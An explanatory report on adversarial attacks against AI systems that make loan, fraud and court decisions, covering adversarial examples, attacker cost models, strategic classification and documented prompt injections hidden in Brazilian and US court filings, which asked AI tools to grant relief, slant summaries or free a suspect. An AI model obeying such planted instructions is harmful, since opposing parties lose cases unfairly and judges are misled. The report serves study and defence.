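# Adversarial robustness of AI systems that enforce rules and make consequential decisions

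## AI systems that enforce rules, and inputs made to fool them

An AI enforcer is an AI system that applies a rule to someone with financial or legal consequences, for example by refusing a loan or closing a seller's account. The judged party is the person or organisation the system makes a decision about. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for its decisions. Judged parties usually supply much of the input and benefit from a favourable decision, so some will look for inputs that get them one regardless of the merits of their case. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep deciding correctly despite these attempts.

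### The parts of a loan refusal

A woman applies to an online lender for a personal loan, and the lender turns her down a minute later. The input to that decision, x, is a row of data: her income, her debts, how much of her credit card limit she uses, the purpose of the loan, where she lives, and her credit bureau record. A trained model uses the row to compute one number, f(x), which here is the estimated probability that she will not repay. The lender has set a threshold of 0.20, and a line of ordinary code refuses every applicant at or above it. If her f(x) is 0.23, she does not get the loan.

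The threshold for approving a loan depends on what wrong decisions cost. Suppose a bad loan loses the lender $4,000 and a good one earns $1,000. If the probability of default is p, lending is profitable on average when (1 − p) × 1,000 is more than p × 4,000, which means when p is below 0.20. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) gives the general form: count the wrong decisions of each kind that a threshold produces, multiply each count by the cost of one such error, and add the results. This assumes that about 19 in 100 applicants who score 0.19 will default, which is no longer true once applicants have shaped their data to get that score.

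The applicant at 0.23 needs only one version of her application to score below 0.20. How many versions she can submit depends on which fields she can change. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) used about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, and treated six inputs as ones an applicant could plausibly manipulate: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit balance, share of the credit limit in use, loan purpose and postcode. It held all other inputs fixed.

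She can also change these fields honestly. If she pays off a card, her score and her risk both fall, and the rule works as intended. Merely stating a lower balance reduces her score but not her risk.

A loan scorer of this sort is a typed decision model, which returns only a probability, an option or a score. The other main kind of AI enforcer is the language-model judge, which reads a case and returns a verdict or score. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, represents such a judge as R = P(X, C), where X is the material under judgment, C is the context (instructions, criteria and perhaps some worked examples), and R is the result, which can be a score, a label, a ranking or written reasons. X corresponds to x in the loan example. But X and C often both reach the model as text, so a judged party can write something into X that reads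 as though it belonged to C. This is called prompt injection, and hidden instructions of this kind have already appeared in court filings.

### Where AI enforcers work in 2026

Some AI enforcers decide alone. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a filing by a US lending marketplace, reports that 91% of its loans in the first half of 2026 were fully automated, meaning that nobody at the company had to step in between the first rate request and the funding of the loan (or its approval, for car and home-equity loans). The figure covers only loans made, so it does not show how many refusals a person reviewed. Upstart also uses AI to verify income and identity and to detect fraud, so a single application may pass through several AI enforcers in turn. Online platforms apply their own rules on a far larger scale. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million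 content moderation decisions* (2026), they reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years, though the count does not separate out automated decisions. Some prediction markets let AI settle bets. Other systems draft for a human, as when a judge uses a language model to prepare a ruling, or when the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review. The distinction is not always clear. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) lists risk assessment in criminal justice and the screening of job applicants among current uses, and a screener that rejects a candidate before any recruiter opens the file has in effect decided alone.

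### Adversarial examples

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example in the usual laboratory way, as a natural-looking input made from a real one by a small, well-crafted change intended to produce a wrong output. In the standard illustration, a network mislabels an altered photograph of a panda, though a person sees no difference between it and the original. Keeping the change small guarantees that the right answer stays the same. A change to a loan application or a legal claim doesn't need to be invisible, but it must pass whatever checks the operator runs and leave the right answer the same. The term here therefore covers any input deliberately changed so that a model gives a wrong output.

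*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, traces the idea of adversarial examples to a 1988 paper and then to 2004, when two teams demonstrated them against the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. The name dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which found that every image tested could be given a wrong label by a neural network after a change that was hard to see. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a one-step method for making such inputs and an explanation that surprised people who had blamed the complexity of deep networks. Simple models are vulnerable too, because when a model adds up hundreds of weighted inputs, small changes to each one can all push the total in the same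 direction and change it a lot.

Attackers usually find adversarial examples through input optimisation, a systematic search for an input that gets the verdict they want. In the loan example, the applicant searches the rows they can submit for one that brings f(x) under 0.20. The difficulty of the search depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can calculate which way to push each field. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box attacks into those where the model returns its score and those where it returns only the final decision. They also recognise a range of grey-box cases, in which the attacker knows, say, the model's design but not its weights. A loan applicant normally sees only the decision, but if the lender also quotes an interest rate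 that depends on risk, the rate works as a rough score.

An attacker without access to a model can also build adversarial examples against a different one, because examples that fool one model tend to fool others. This is called transfer, and Szegedy and his co-authors measured it in their first paper on the subject. The figures below are for one small network that reads handwritten digits and made no errors on these digits before they were altered. Size is the typical change per pixel, on a scale where the difference between black and white is 1.

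| Source of the change | Size | Digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.1 | 0% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 5% |
| Search against a different, linear model | 0.1 | 35.9% |
| Search against the network itself | 0.058 | 100% |

Changes made to fool another model also fooled the network more than a third of the time, while noise of the same size had no effect. But transfer between models is inconsistent, with error rates from 2% to 87% across the other pairs in the same experiment. Those rates include some errors the models made even without the changes.

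### Why ordinary accuracy says little

To validate a scoring model, a lender typically sets aside some past loans, runs the model on them and counts the errors. The resulting error rate is an average over the people who applied, so it doesn't measure how the model handles someone who deliberately searches for inputs that fool it. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a case will rarely find. A test set is also a random sample, so it is likely to miss them.

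Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, the same type of model as many traditional credit scorecards, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered by their one-step method. They compared classifiers like this to a Potemkin village because such models work well on ordinary inputs but fail on unusual ones.

Unlike that attacker, who could alter every pixel, a loan applicant can alter only some fields. With changes confined to the six fields above, the damage is smaller but still serious. One of the models that Niewzwaag and colleagues tested, a transformer adapted to tables of data, was right on 82% of ordinary cases and caught 76% of the loans that went bad. Under the attack that hurt it most, accuracy fell to 77% and the share of bad loans caught fell to 51%, so the share that got through doubled, from 24% to almost 50%.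 Accuracy fell only five points because about four loans in five are good, and an attacker has no reason to alter those applications. This counts against using accuracy to judge whether a model is fit for use. The test assumed an attacker with full access to the model and a lender that verifies nothing, so a real applicant should have less success.

In Baviskar's test of a small neural network on credit data, changes of at most 0.05 to each standardised input cut accuracy from 81% to 74%. They also widened the average gap between predicted and actual default rates from 0.045 to 0.081 and raised the estimate of expected losses on the loan book by about 5%. The attack pushed each case toward any error, including the refusal of good customers, which no applicant would want. The test is therefore better evidence that the scores are fragile than of how much a dishonest borrower would profit.

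### Trying again

A low error rate also looks different to someone who can apply more than once. Suppose a model wrongly approves 1% of bad applications, and a refused applicant may change some details and resubmit. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is 0.99ⁿ, and the chance of at least one wrong approval is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.366, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches 95% at the 299th. Cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, lowers the chance for 100 attempts to just under 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts again has a chance of about 63%.

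Independence is a big assumption, and it can fail in either direction. A fixed model gives the same answer each time it receives the same row. The 1% may also be an average over a few applicants whose attempts always succeed and many whose attempts never do, perhaps because they are rejected for a bureau record they cannot change. In that case, 100 attempts achieve no more than one, and the chance for an applicant picked at random stays at 1%.

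A guided search does better than the formula because the searcher can use each answer to choose the next query. If a form has ten yes-or-no fields and exactly one of the 1,024 combinations wins approval, guessing without repeats takes about 512 tries on average. If the system also shows its score, and each field affects the score separately, the applicant can flip one field at a time, keep the flips that help, and finish in 11 queries. Real models are less simple, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, including attacks on systems that reveal only the decision. A cap on applications per person makes such a search harder to run against the lender directly, but it does not stop applicants from practicing on a substitute model. This is one reason transfer matters to an operator who has kept the model secret.

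### Three places to attack

Companies can try to fool a model by changing the accounts they submit, just as an applicant can change her application. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (2025), whose team worked with two accountants and a lawyer, reports optimised accounts that inflated earnings by over 100% while lowering fraud-risk scores by 15%. The attack had to fool two models at once, but both used ratios from the same annual filing. A fraud detector provides a weaker second check than it appears to when it relies on the same document as the model it protects.

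Instead of altering the application, an attacker can corrupt a source the model consults, such as the credit bureau record behind the loan score or a web page that a language-model judge looks up to establish a fact. The operator may never think of these sources as input from the party being judged. The attacker needs some control over the source, which an ordinary applicant often lacks, although anyone can publish a web page.

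Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the finished model favours certain cases. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* describes a hiring manager who poisons a screening system so that it scores certain applicants above others. In lending, a group of borrowers might repay a run of small loans so that the next version of the model rates applicants like them as lower risk. Poisoning takes either an insider or a lot of patience, plus some luck about which data the operator keeps.

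The main subject from here on is changing the case presented to an AI enforcer. Every judged party can attempt this, because parties come before the enforcer by submitting a case.

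## Writing down who would attack and what they would gain

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, controls and knows, and what resources the attacker has. An operator needs one before choosing a defence, because measures that stop one borrower from overstating her income may do nothing against a gang with thousands of stolen card numbers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls for clearly stated threat models whose attackers have goals taken from real systems.

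### Six questions about the attacker

The table fills in a threat model for a dishonest loan applicant and for a ring that pays with stolen cards.

| Question | Loan applicant | Fraud ring |
|---|---|---|
| What wrong outcome must the operator prevent? | Approval of a loan she is unlikely to repay | Approval of a payment the cardholder never made |
| Who profits from it? | The applicant, and perhaps a broker on commission | The ring, on every payment |
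| Which inputs do they control? | Stated income, debts, loan purpose, address | Card type, email address, device, amount, timing |
| What do they know of the model? | The decision, perhaps a quoted rate, and advice found online | Thousands of past decisions, perhaps enough to train a substitute model |
| How many tries do they get? | A few per lender | At least one per stolen card |
| What does each try cost? | An evening's work, plus a penalty if the lender spots a false statement | The price of a card number, with little fear of a penalty under a false name |

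The attacker is sometimes someone other than the party being judged. On an online marketplace, a seller might file false complaints to get a rival's account closed, so the operator has to worry about wrongful penalties as well as wrongful approvals.

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker may have, including control of the training data, the model and its source code. The applicant normally has only two. She controls the data the model sees when it decides, and she can submit queries. The ring has the same two capabilities but a better starting point. The applicant has to start from her own finances, which may be far from the threshold, while the ring can start with the stolen cards that already look least suspicious.

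An operator can always drop the inputs that attackers control, but doing so can make the system less accurate. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) measured this loss on three datasets in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. For card payments, they assumed that a fraudster could change three inputs (card type, email domain and device), and dropping those cut accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%. For home loans, they assumed that 28 of 33 inputs were open to change, and dropping those cut accuracy from 68% to 55.6%, not much better than a coin toss. A detector of Twitter bots lost only 0.2 percentage points.

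Operators rarely know what an attack costs the attacker. Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound on the cost is enough, since a system that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. Overestimating the cost is dangerous. In their tests, an attacker willing to spend a hundred times what the defence had allowed for still made a large profit.

### The attacker's sum

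An attack pays on average when

pG − c − qS > 0,

where p is the chance of success, G the gain, c the cost of the attempt, q the chance of being caught and S the sanction. Suppose a false approval is worth $5,000 to an applicant. Doctoring the application costs $50 and works 30% of the time, and the lender catches 10% of such attempts, each at a cost to the applicant of $10,000. The attack is then worth

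0.3 × 5,000 − 50 − 0.1 × 10,000 = $450.

If the lender catches 15%, the last term rises to $1,500 and the attack loses $50. The break-even detection rate is 14.5%. This assumes that applicants know q, but most can only guess, so deterrence depends on what they believe the detection rate to be. If the lender also recovers the money from people it catches, S should include that loss.

S can also be zero. If a lender's only response to a false income figure is to refuse the loan, the applicant's expected gain is $1,450, and better detection changes that only if it also lowers p. Courts, by contrast, can fine a party or a lawyer.

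The operator can estimate p by testing. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) sets an attack's chance of success at one minus the model's measured robustness to that attack. The flip rate, a related measure, is the share of initially correct decisions that an attack makes wrong. G depends more on the attacker's plans. Kireev and colleagues estimate the average profit from a successful attack at roughly $10 to $125 for card payments, depending on the model, and $400,000 to $600,000 for home loans. The home-loan figure presumably counts the whole loan as profit, which is right for an attacker who plans to disappear with the money but far too high for one who hopes to repay it.

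The operator, too, has to weigh the harm from attacks and their likely frequency against the cost of a more robust model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) makes this comparison and finds that in many cases the more robust model isn't worth the money, because attacks are too rare. It also rates a customer-facing fraud model as a more likely target than an internal one, and by that standard nearly all AI systems that enforce rules are among the more likely targets.

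### When one attack works many times

So far the applicant has paid for her attack and used it once. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, value a cyberattack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. Applied to the loan example, with a development cost D and N uses, the sum becomes

N(pG − c − qS) − D.

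If D is $20,000, no single applicant would pay it for an expected gain of $450. A ring would break even on the 45th use and be $25,000 ahead after 100 uses.

With detection at 15%, each use loses $50 on average if uses succeed or fail independently, so repeating a trick adds to the expected loss. But if 30% of tricks work every time and the rest never do, the ring can try a trick once, at the same average loss, and continue only if it works. Each later use of a working trick then brings in an average of 5,000 − 50 − 1,500 = $3,450. To make a working trick unprofitable, the lender would have to catch more than 49.5% of its uses. It might manage this by comparing applications with each other, because a trick is easier to notice on its hundredth use than on its first.

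Language models lower both c and D. Carlini and colleagues argued that attackers used to choose between a generic attack on many targets and a tailored attack on one, and that cheap automated reading and writing would let them tailor attacks to many targets. Their examples were ransomware and phishing, but much the same has happened to job applications. A careful application was once evidence of a good candidate because it took effort to write. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) describes how generative AI has removed most of that effort. In the loan example, cutting c from $50 to $5 hardly matters, but cutting D from $20,000 to $400 would put the attack within reach of a single applicant.

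### Strategic classification

The attacker's sum takes the operator's rule as given. An operator who expects people to do this sum can choose a different rule. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled this as a game with two moves. The operator first publishes a rule f, which gives each row of data x either 1 (accept) or −1 (refuse). Each person then changes her row from x to the x′ that maximises

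f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. Acceptance instead of refusal raises f by 2, so a refused person moves only if she can reach an accepted row for less than 2. This is the attacker's sum with certain success, no risk of being caught and the gain set at 2. If Δ(x) is the row she ends up with and h(x) is the right answer for her original row, the operator wants the f that maximises the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x).

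Suppose applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those at 50 or above deserve a loan. Raising a score by one point costs $250 and a loan is worth $5,000, so anyone less than 20 points short of the threshold will pay to reach it. If the lender publishes a threshold of 50, everyone above 30 gets a loan. If it publishes 70, only people above 50 get one, and its decisions are all correct.

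Finding the best rule is harder when there are many inputs. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for "separable" costs, where the cost of a move is roughly the cost of the new position minus the cost of the old one. For general costs, they proved that even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, basing costs on the revenue a spammer loses by changing a message, for example by removing the link it was meant to promote. Their approach beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were only roughly right.

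In the model, the operator publishes its rule because secrets leak. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that secrecy can also greatly reduce the operator's accuracy, because the operator can no longer predict how people will respond.

### Fraud, gaming and real improvement

Hardt and colleagues define gaming as getting an unintended advantage by means that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. In their example, a school learns that pupils from homes with many books do better, and parents who hear of this can fill an attic with books nobody reads. The school's data are then true but no longer predict much. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) gives an example from lending, in which a borrower opens extra credit cards to raise her score. In fraud the data are false, as when a borrower understates her card balance.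 Real improvement, such as paying off the card, changes both the data and the outcome the operator cares about.

Checking documents works only against fraud. The books in the attic are real and buying them carries no sanction, so q and S drop out of the calculation. To counter gaming, the operator has to give less weight to inputs that people can change easily without changing the outcome. Past data alone will not identify those inputs. Records may show that people with several cards repay more often, but not whether opening a card makes anyone more likely to repay. According to Podimata, a 2020 paper by Miller and co-authors proved that designing a rule that rewards improvement and discourages gaming is equivalent to working out what causes what.

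An operator who knows the causes may still fail to encourage improvement. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that people will improve only if some honest route is more cost-efficient than every way of gaming. If paying off debt costs $250 per point and opening credit cards costs $40 per point, applicants will open cards. The 2026 paper studies rules with several levels, which people can move up and down over time, as a way to make lasting improvement worthwhile.

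The original model leaves out improvement because it scores the operator against h(x), the right answer before anyone responded to the rule. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) gives an example in which the operator can learn a perfect rule if people improve, but makes many errors with any rule if they only game it. But the paper also proves that some problems are learnable when people game the rule and unlearnable when they improve.

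### What a hardened rule costs honest applicants

The threshold of 70 made every decision correct, but it did so by making qualified applicants between 50 and 70 pay up to $5,000 to be accepted. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of this cost over all qualified people the social burden:

B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1 | qualified ].

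In the example it works out as follows.

| Published threshold | Correct decisions | Average burden on a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | $0 |
| 60 | 90% | $250 |
| 70 | 100% | $1,000 |

Moving the threshold halfway gets half the gain in accuracy for a quarter of the burden. Milli and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, any rule that is more accurate against strategic applicants than the ordinary threshold also puts a higher burden on qualified people. Earlier research had mostly looked at the two extremes, and they recommend that operators consider the thresholds in between.

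They assume that looking more creditworthy always takes more effort. Adversarial examples violate this assumption, because an edit that takes little effort can change a score a lot. Training a model to resist such edits could therefore improve its accuracy without making approval harder for people who would never have used them.

The burden also falls unevenly. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A higher threshold therefore widens the gap in burden between the two groups, and the gap grows faster if raising a score is also harder for Black borrowers, for instance because of lower wages. The study used real scores but assumed how hard it is to raise them, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

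Later work has found that common fairness checks can miss this. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) shows that accepting the same share of qualified people from each group does not guarantee similar burdens. Suppose a lender refuses 20% of qualified applicants in each of two groups, and each point costs $250 to gain. If the refused applicants are 2 points short in one group and 20 in the other, the average burden per qualified applicant is $100 in the first group and $1,000 in the second. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) argues against all fixed thresholds because they cannot treat similar people similarly. With the threshold at 70, an applicant at 51 can afford to reach it, but one at 49 cannot.

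Randomness is one possible remedy. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) found that the most accurate rule may have to be partly random, though Podimata warns that deciding people's cases by chance can be legally problematic. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, have the operator publish several possible rules and commit to using one of them, like a firm that says its interview will cover one of two subjects. In one simulation, accuracy rose from 88.4% with a single published rule that accounted for gaming to 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. In another, the social burden fell at first as the number of possible rules grew, then rose. These gains depend on people preparing for every published rule, and some applicants would surely gamble on one.

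Most of this research assumes that people respond perfectly to the rule. Podimata reports that standard methods become brittle when people don't. Milli and colleagues suggest raising a threshold gradually, as people learn how to game it, so that qualified applicants don't face a higher bar while few people know the tricks. If the problem is fraud, a lender may not need to raise the threshold. Asking for payslips makes it riskier to lie about income, and honest applicants only have to find them.

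## Real attempts to manipulate AI decision systems

Courts are a good place to look for real attacks because filings go on the record, and a judge who finds a hidden instruction in one usually writes an order about it. A lender that catches an applicant trying the same thing has little reason to tell anyone. The best-documented cases come from Brazil, where courts found dozens of prompt injections in 2026.

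### A labour claim in Parauapebas

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, ruled on a worker's claim for severance pay, overtime and hazard pay. The court used Galileu, an AI tool that a regional labour court in the south had built and the labour courts' national council later adopted nationwide. Galileu flagged an attempted manipulation in the worker's petition and alerted the judge, according to the southern court's statement in AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026).

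A worker's petition to a Brazilian court contained a sentence in white letters on a white page. *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) reports that the text was an instruction for an AI to contest the claim only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. The judge fined the worker's two lawyers R$84,200, which is 10% of the sum claimed. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* puts the fine at about $16,000. The lawyers publicly rejected the fine and said they had wanted to protect their client from AI.

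Their wording gives this defence some support. Contesting a claim and challenging its documents are jobs for the defendant's lawyers, so the instruction reads as if it was meant for an AI that the employer might use, not for Galileu. That would still be an attempt to win by sabotaging the other side. It had little chance of working, because the employer defaulted. According to an article published by OAB-MT, a state branch of Brazil's bar association, the worker won part of the claim because of that default. The court fined the lawyers but did not throw out their client's case. *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* (Sofia, 2026) reports that a US court later cited the episode.

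### More cases, once courts began to look

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for most non-constitutional cases, began looking into hidden commands at about the same time. STJ's *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação* (2026) records that the court's technology committee discussed a press report about them on 13 May. The court opened an internal inquiry on 20 May. On 3 June its AI staff gave the committee a first analysis of how to detect the commands, according to STJ's *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026).

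Two days later Ferraz (2026), in *Prompt injection no TJMG*, reported that the court had counted at least 11 cases from four states. By 11 November the count had reached at least 40 filings, according to VEJA's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (2026). RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) reports that the television programme Fantástico, in a wider count, found 83 cases across state courts, the Superior Court of Justice and the Supreme Court.

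The rise from 11 to 40 doesn't mean that hidden instructions became four times as common. The 11 are cases and the 40 are filings, and one case can contain several filings. The court had also barely begun to search in June.

Tavares, Ferraz and Bahia Notícias' *TJ-BA flagra tentativa de fraude envolvendo IA em julgamento de Habeas Corpus* describe four of the cases in state courts.

| Court | What the hidden text asked an AI to do | Who noticed | What followed |
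|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | Grant free legal aid and urgent relief in a suit against a bank | The court, while using its own AI tools | The judge demanded an explanation |
| Ibirité | Slant any summary toward the claimant and against a bank | The bank's lawyers | R$8,100 fine, referral to the bar and police |
| Belo Horizonte | Grant requests without careful analysis | The judge | A fine and the same referrals |
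| Bahia | Release a murder suspect from pretrial detention | The court's technical staff | Release denied, referral to the bar and prosecutors |

The São Paulo petition dated from 2025, but nobody noticed the text until May 2026, so it had been in the court's system for more than four months. In Ibirité, the instruction ran through all 20 pages of an appeal and was found by the people who had the most to lose from it. Opponents in court can catch such text because they have a reason to read every page. An AI enforcer that decides loans or reinstates sellers' accounts lacks this check because no opposing party sees the application.

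### Two cases at the Supreme Court

Brazil's Supreme Court first found hidden text in a filing in September 2026. A lawyer appealing for a public servant who had lost her post in a dispute over racial quotas had hidden two identical passages in the filing. The passages, more than 400 words long either each or in total, argued his side and stated the outcome he wanted. Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026) reports that a tool built by the court's own technology staff detected them.

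The lawyer admitted it, but said that his client had known nothing and that he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not examined his argument. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) reports that the first two justices to vote, Cristiano Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes, wanted to fine him two minimum monthly wages, or R$3,242. Zanin added that he does not use AI to analyse cases.

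Much of this text would have been ordinary advocacy if readers could see it. A check for text that people can't see would stop it, but a filter that searches for instructions to an AI might not.

On 30 September Moraes fined a second lawyer R$5,000. The lawyer was defending a man accused over the 8 January 2023 attacks on government buildings, and his petition contained a hidden instruction to refuse all commands from GPT. The instruction seems unlikely to have helped the client, since at best it would have stopped a tool from working. *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) reports that the lawyer denied writing the line and said a colleague had sent him the finished document to file. According to RedeTV!, he has appealed.

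The law firm in the São Paulo case similarly said that many people help draft its petitions and that it was investigating who had added the text. Operators outside the courts will face the same problem, because brokers, agents and consultants also prepare other people's applications. Moraes dealt with it by fining the lawyer who had signed and filed the petition. An operator can take the same approach only if its forms make someone answerable for the contents.

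The known fines for much the same act range from R$3,242 to R$84,200, a 26-fold difference, so a lawyer weighing whether to try the trick would struggle to estimate the penalty. A referral to the bar could cost the lawyer far more than any of these fines if it led to the loss of a licence.

### A hidden instruction in a court without AI

On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit filed a motion containing instructions to AI in white, 3-point type. He had sued New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination, and the court's chief clerk had refused his request for a default ruling against the company. The hidden text directed any AI that read it to agree with him and help reverse the clerk's refusal. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that he repeated the text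 so that it would enter a model several times.

A plaintiff hid an AI prompt injection in his court filings, and someone at the court noticed that they had more white space than usual. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., pointed out that the court does not process documents with AI, so the attempt could not have succeeded. When Spader ordered the plaintiff to explain himself, he hid more text in his reply and again on the morning of the hearing, this time jokes and a link to a video. Spader revoked the plaintiff's right to file electronically. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes the case as apparently the first documented attack of this kind on a US court and the first sanction for one.

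The plaintiff called his hidden text an audit of the court's systems. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, quotes his argument that either no AI would read the filing and nobody would ever discover the text, or an AI would read it and so confirm that the court used one. In fact, the court used no AI, and a person discovered the text. The argument also leaves out the most important outcome, in which an AI obeys the text, the judge relies on its summary, and the other side loses without knowing why.

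Spader objected to the secrecy. He reasoned that anything meant to influence a decision should be on the record, where the other side can answer it, and he compared the hidden text to an automated agent covertly contacting a juror. He did not object to litigants using AI honestly, which he thought could help people who can't afford a lawyer.

### The edited map

Outside the courts, one reported attack targeted the source used to settle a prediction market, where traders bet on an event and a rule fixed in advance determines who gets paid. The contract, on territorial control in Ukraine, named a particular online map as its source, and someone allegedly edited the map to change the result. The account comes from *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an essay by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall on the website of the venture capital firm a16z crypto. The account is only a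 few sentences long and identifies no culprit, so it is weaker evidence than the court orders.

The case is still useful because the attack would work on any decision-maker bound to follow the map. A language-model judge with the same rule would have read the edited map and paid the wrong people. Hall proposes locking the model and its prompt before anyone bets, which would stop a platform from changing the rules midway. He acknowledges that this would not stop someone from planting a false story in a source the model reads.

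Sources can also be wrong without any attack. Another contract depended on when a US government website would show that a federal shutdown had ended. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly bet that the shutdown would end on the 12th lost. Delays like this can make an attack harder to spot, since a deliberate edit may at first look like a clerical error. Traders can also have large sums at stake, as when they bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit.

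### Attempts and effects

None of these court cases proves that hidden text changed a ruling. In Connecticut no AI read the filing, and in Bahia the judges relied on evidence from the police investigation when they refused to release the suspect. An effect is most plausible in the São Paulo case, because any tool that read the petition during those months would also have read the instruction.

The first of two steps in proving that hidden text had an effect is to show that it changed the tool's output. A court can run the tool on the document as filed and again with the hidden text removed, repeating each run several times if the output varies. It needs the original file and the same version of the tool to do this. Deleting the text without a record protects the tool but destroys the evidence. CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), guidance from the council that oversees Brazil's courts,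 recommends setting suspicious text aside and keeping it, with a record of where it was and why it looked suspicious.

The second step is to show that the judge relied on the changed output. The CNJ guidance warns that a summary can look impartial and still be contaminated, for instance because it omits a relevant argument. A judge who trusts the summary may never look for what is missing. The losing party often doesn't know there was a summary, since only 5.5% of Brazilian judges systematically disclose when they use AI (Motta, 2026, *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*).

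So the lack of a proven effect is weak evidence that the trick fails. Techdirt mentions informal tests by lawyers in which some models pointed out hidden instructions and others did not. Controlled experiments are a much better guide because they can measure how often such text changes a model's decision.

### What the caught cases leave out

Most known attempts are crude, such as instructions in white text that software can read but a person can't see. A program can find this text by comparing what a page displays with what the file contains. The CNJ guidance lists less obvious places for an instruction, including file metadata, images that software converts to text, and the databases a tool searches. An attacker could also use input optimisation to find ordinary, visible wording that sways the model, leaving no odd white space in the filing for a clerk to notice.

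This makes the success rate among caught attempts a poor guide to the success rate among all attempts. Let s be the share of all attempts that succeed, a the chance of catching a successful one and b the chance of catching a failed one. The share of successes among the caught attempts is then

sa / (sa + (1 − s)b).

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts and 300 succeed. If the courts catch 1% of the successes and 20% of the failures, they find 3 successes and 140 failures. The recorded success rate is then about 2%, when the true rate is 30%. If they never catch a success, the recorded rate is 0% whatever the true rate is. Records can also overstate the success rate. For example, a lender that investigates only loans that went bad will mostly find the frauds that worked.

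The total number of attempts is just as uncertain. If the 83 known cases are half of the attempts in Brazilian courts, there were 166 in all, and if they are 5%, there were 1,660. Two separate searches of the same filings would narrow this range. If a scanner finds 60 tampered filings, opposing lawyers find 20, and 15 are on both lists, then the scanner caught 75% of the filings the lawyers found. That suggests a total of about 60 / 0.75 = 80. This method assumes that the two searches are independent, but both would find white text easily and miss subtle wording, so the true total would probably be higher than 80.

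The counts also don't give a base rate, which an operator needs to decide how much to spend on defence. Calculating the rate requires the number of filings searched. Forty tampered filings would be 0.4% of 10,000 but 0.004% of a million. A court that scans every filing it receives could publish both the total and the number it finds tampered with.

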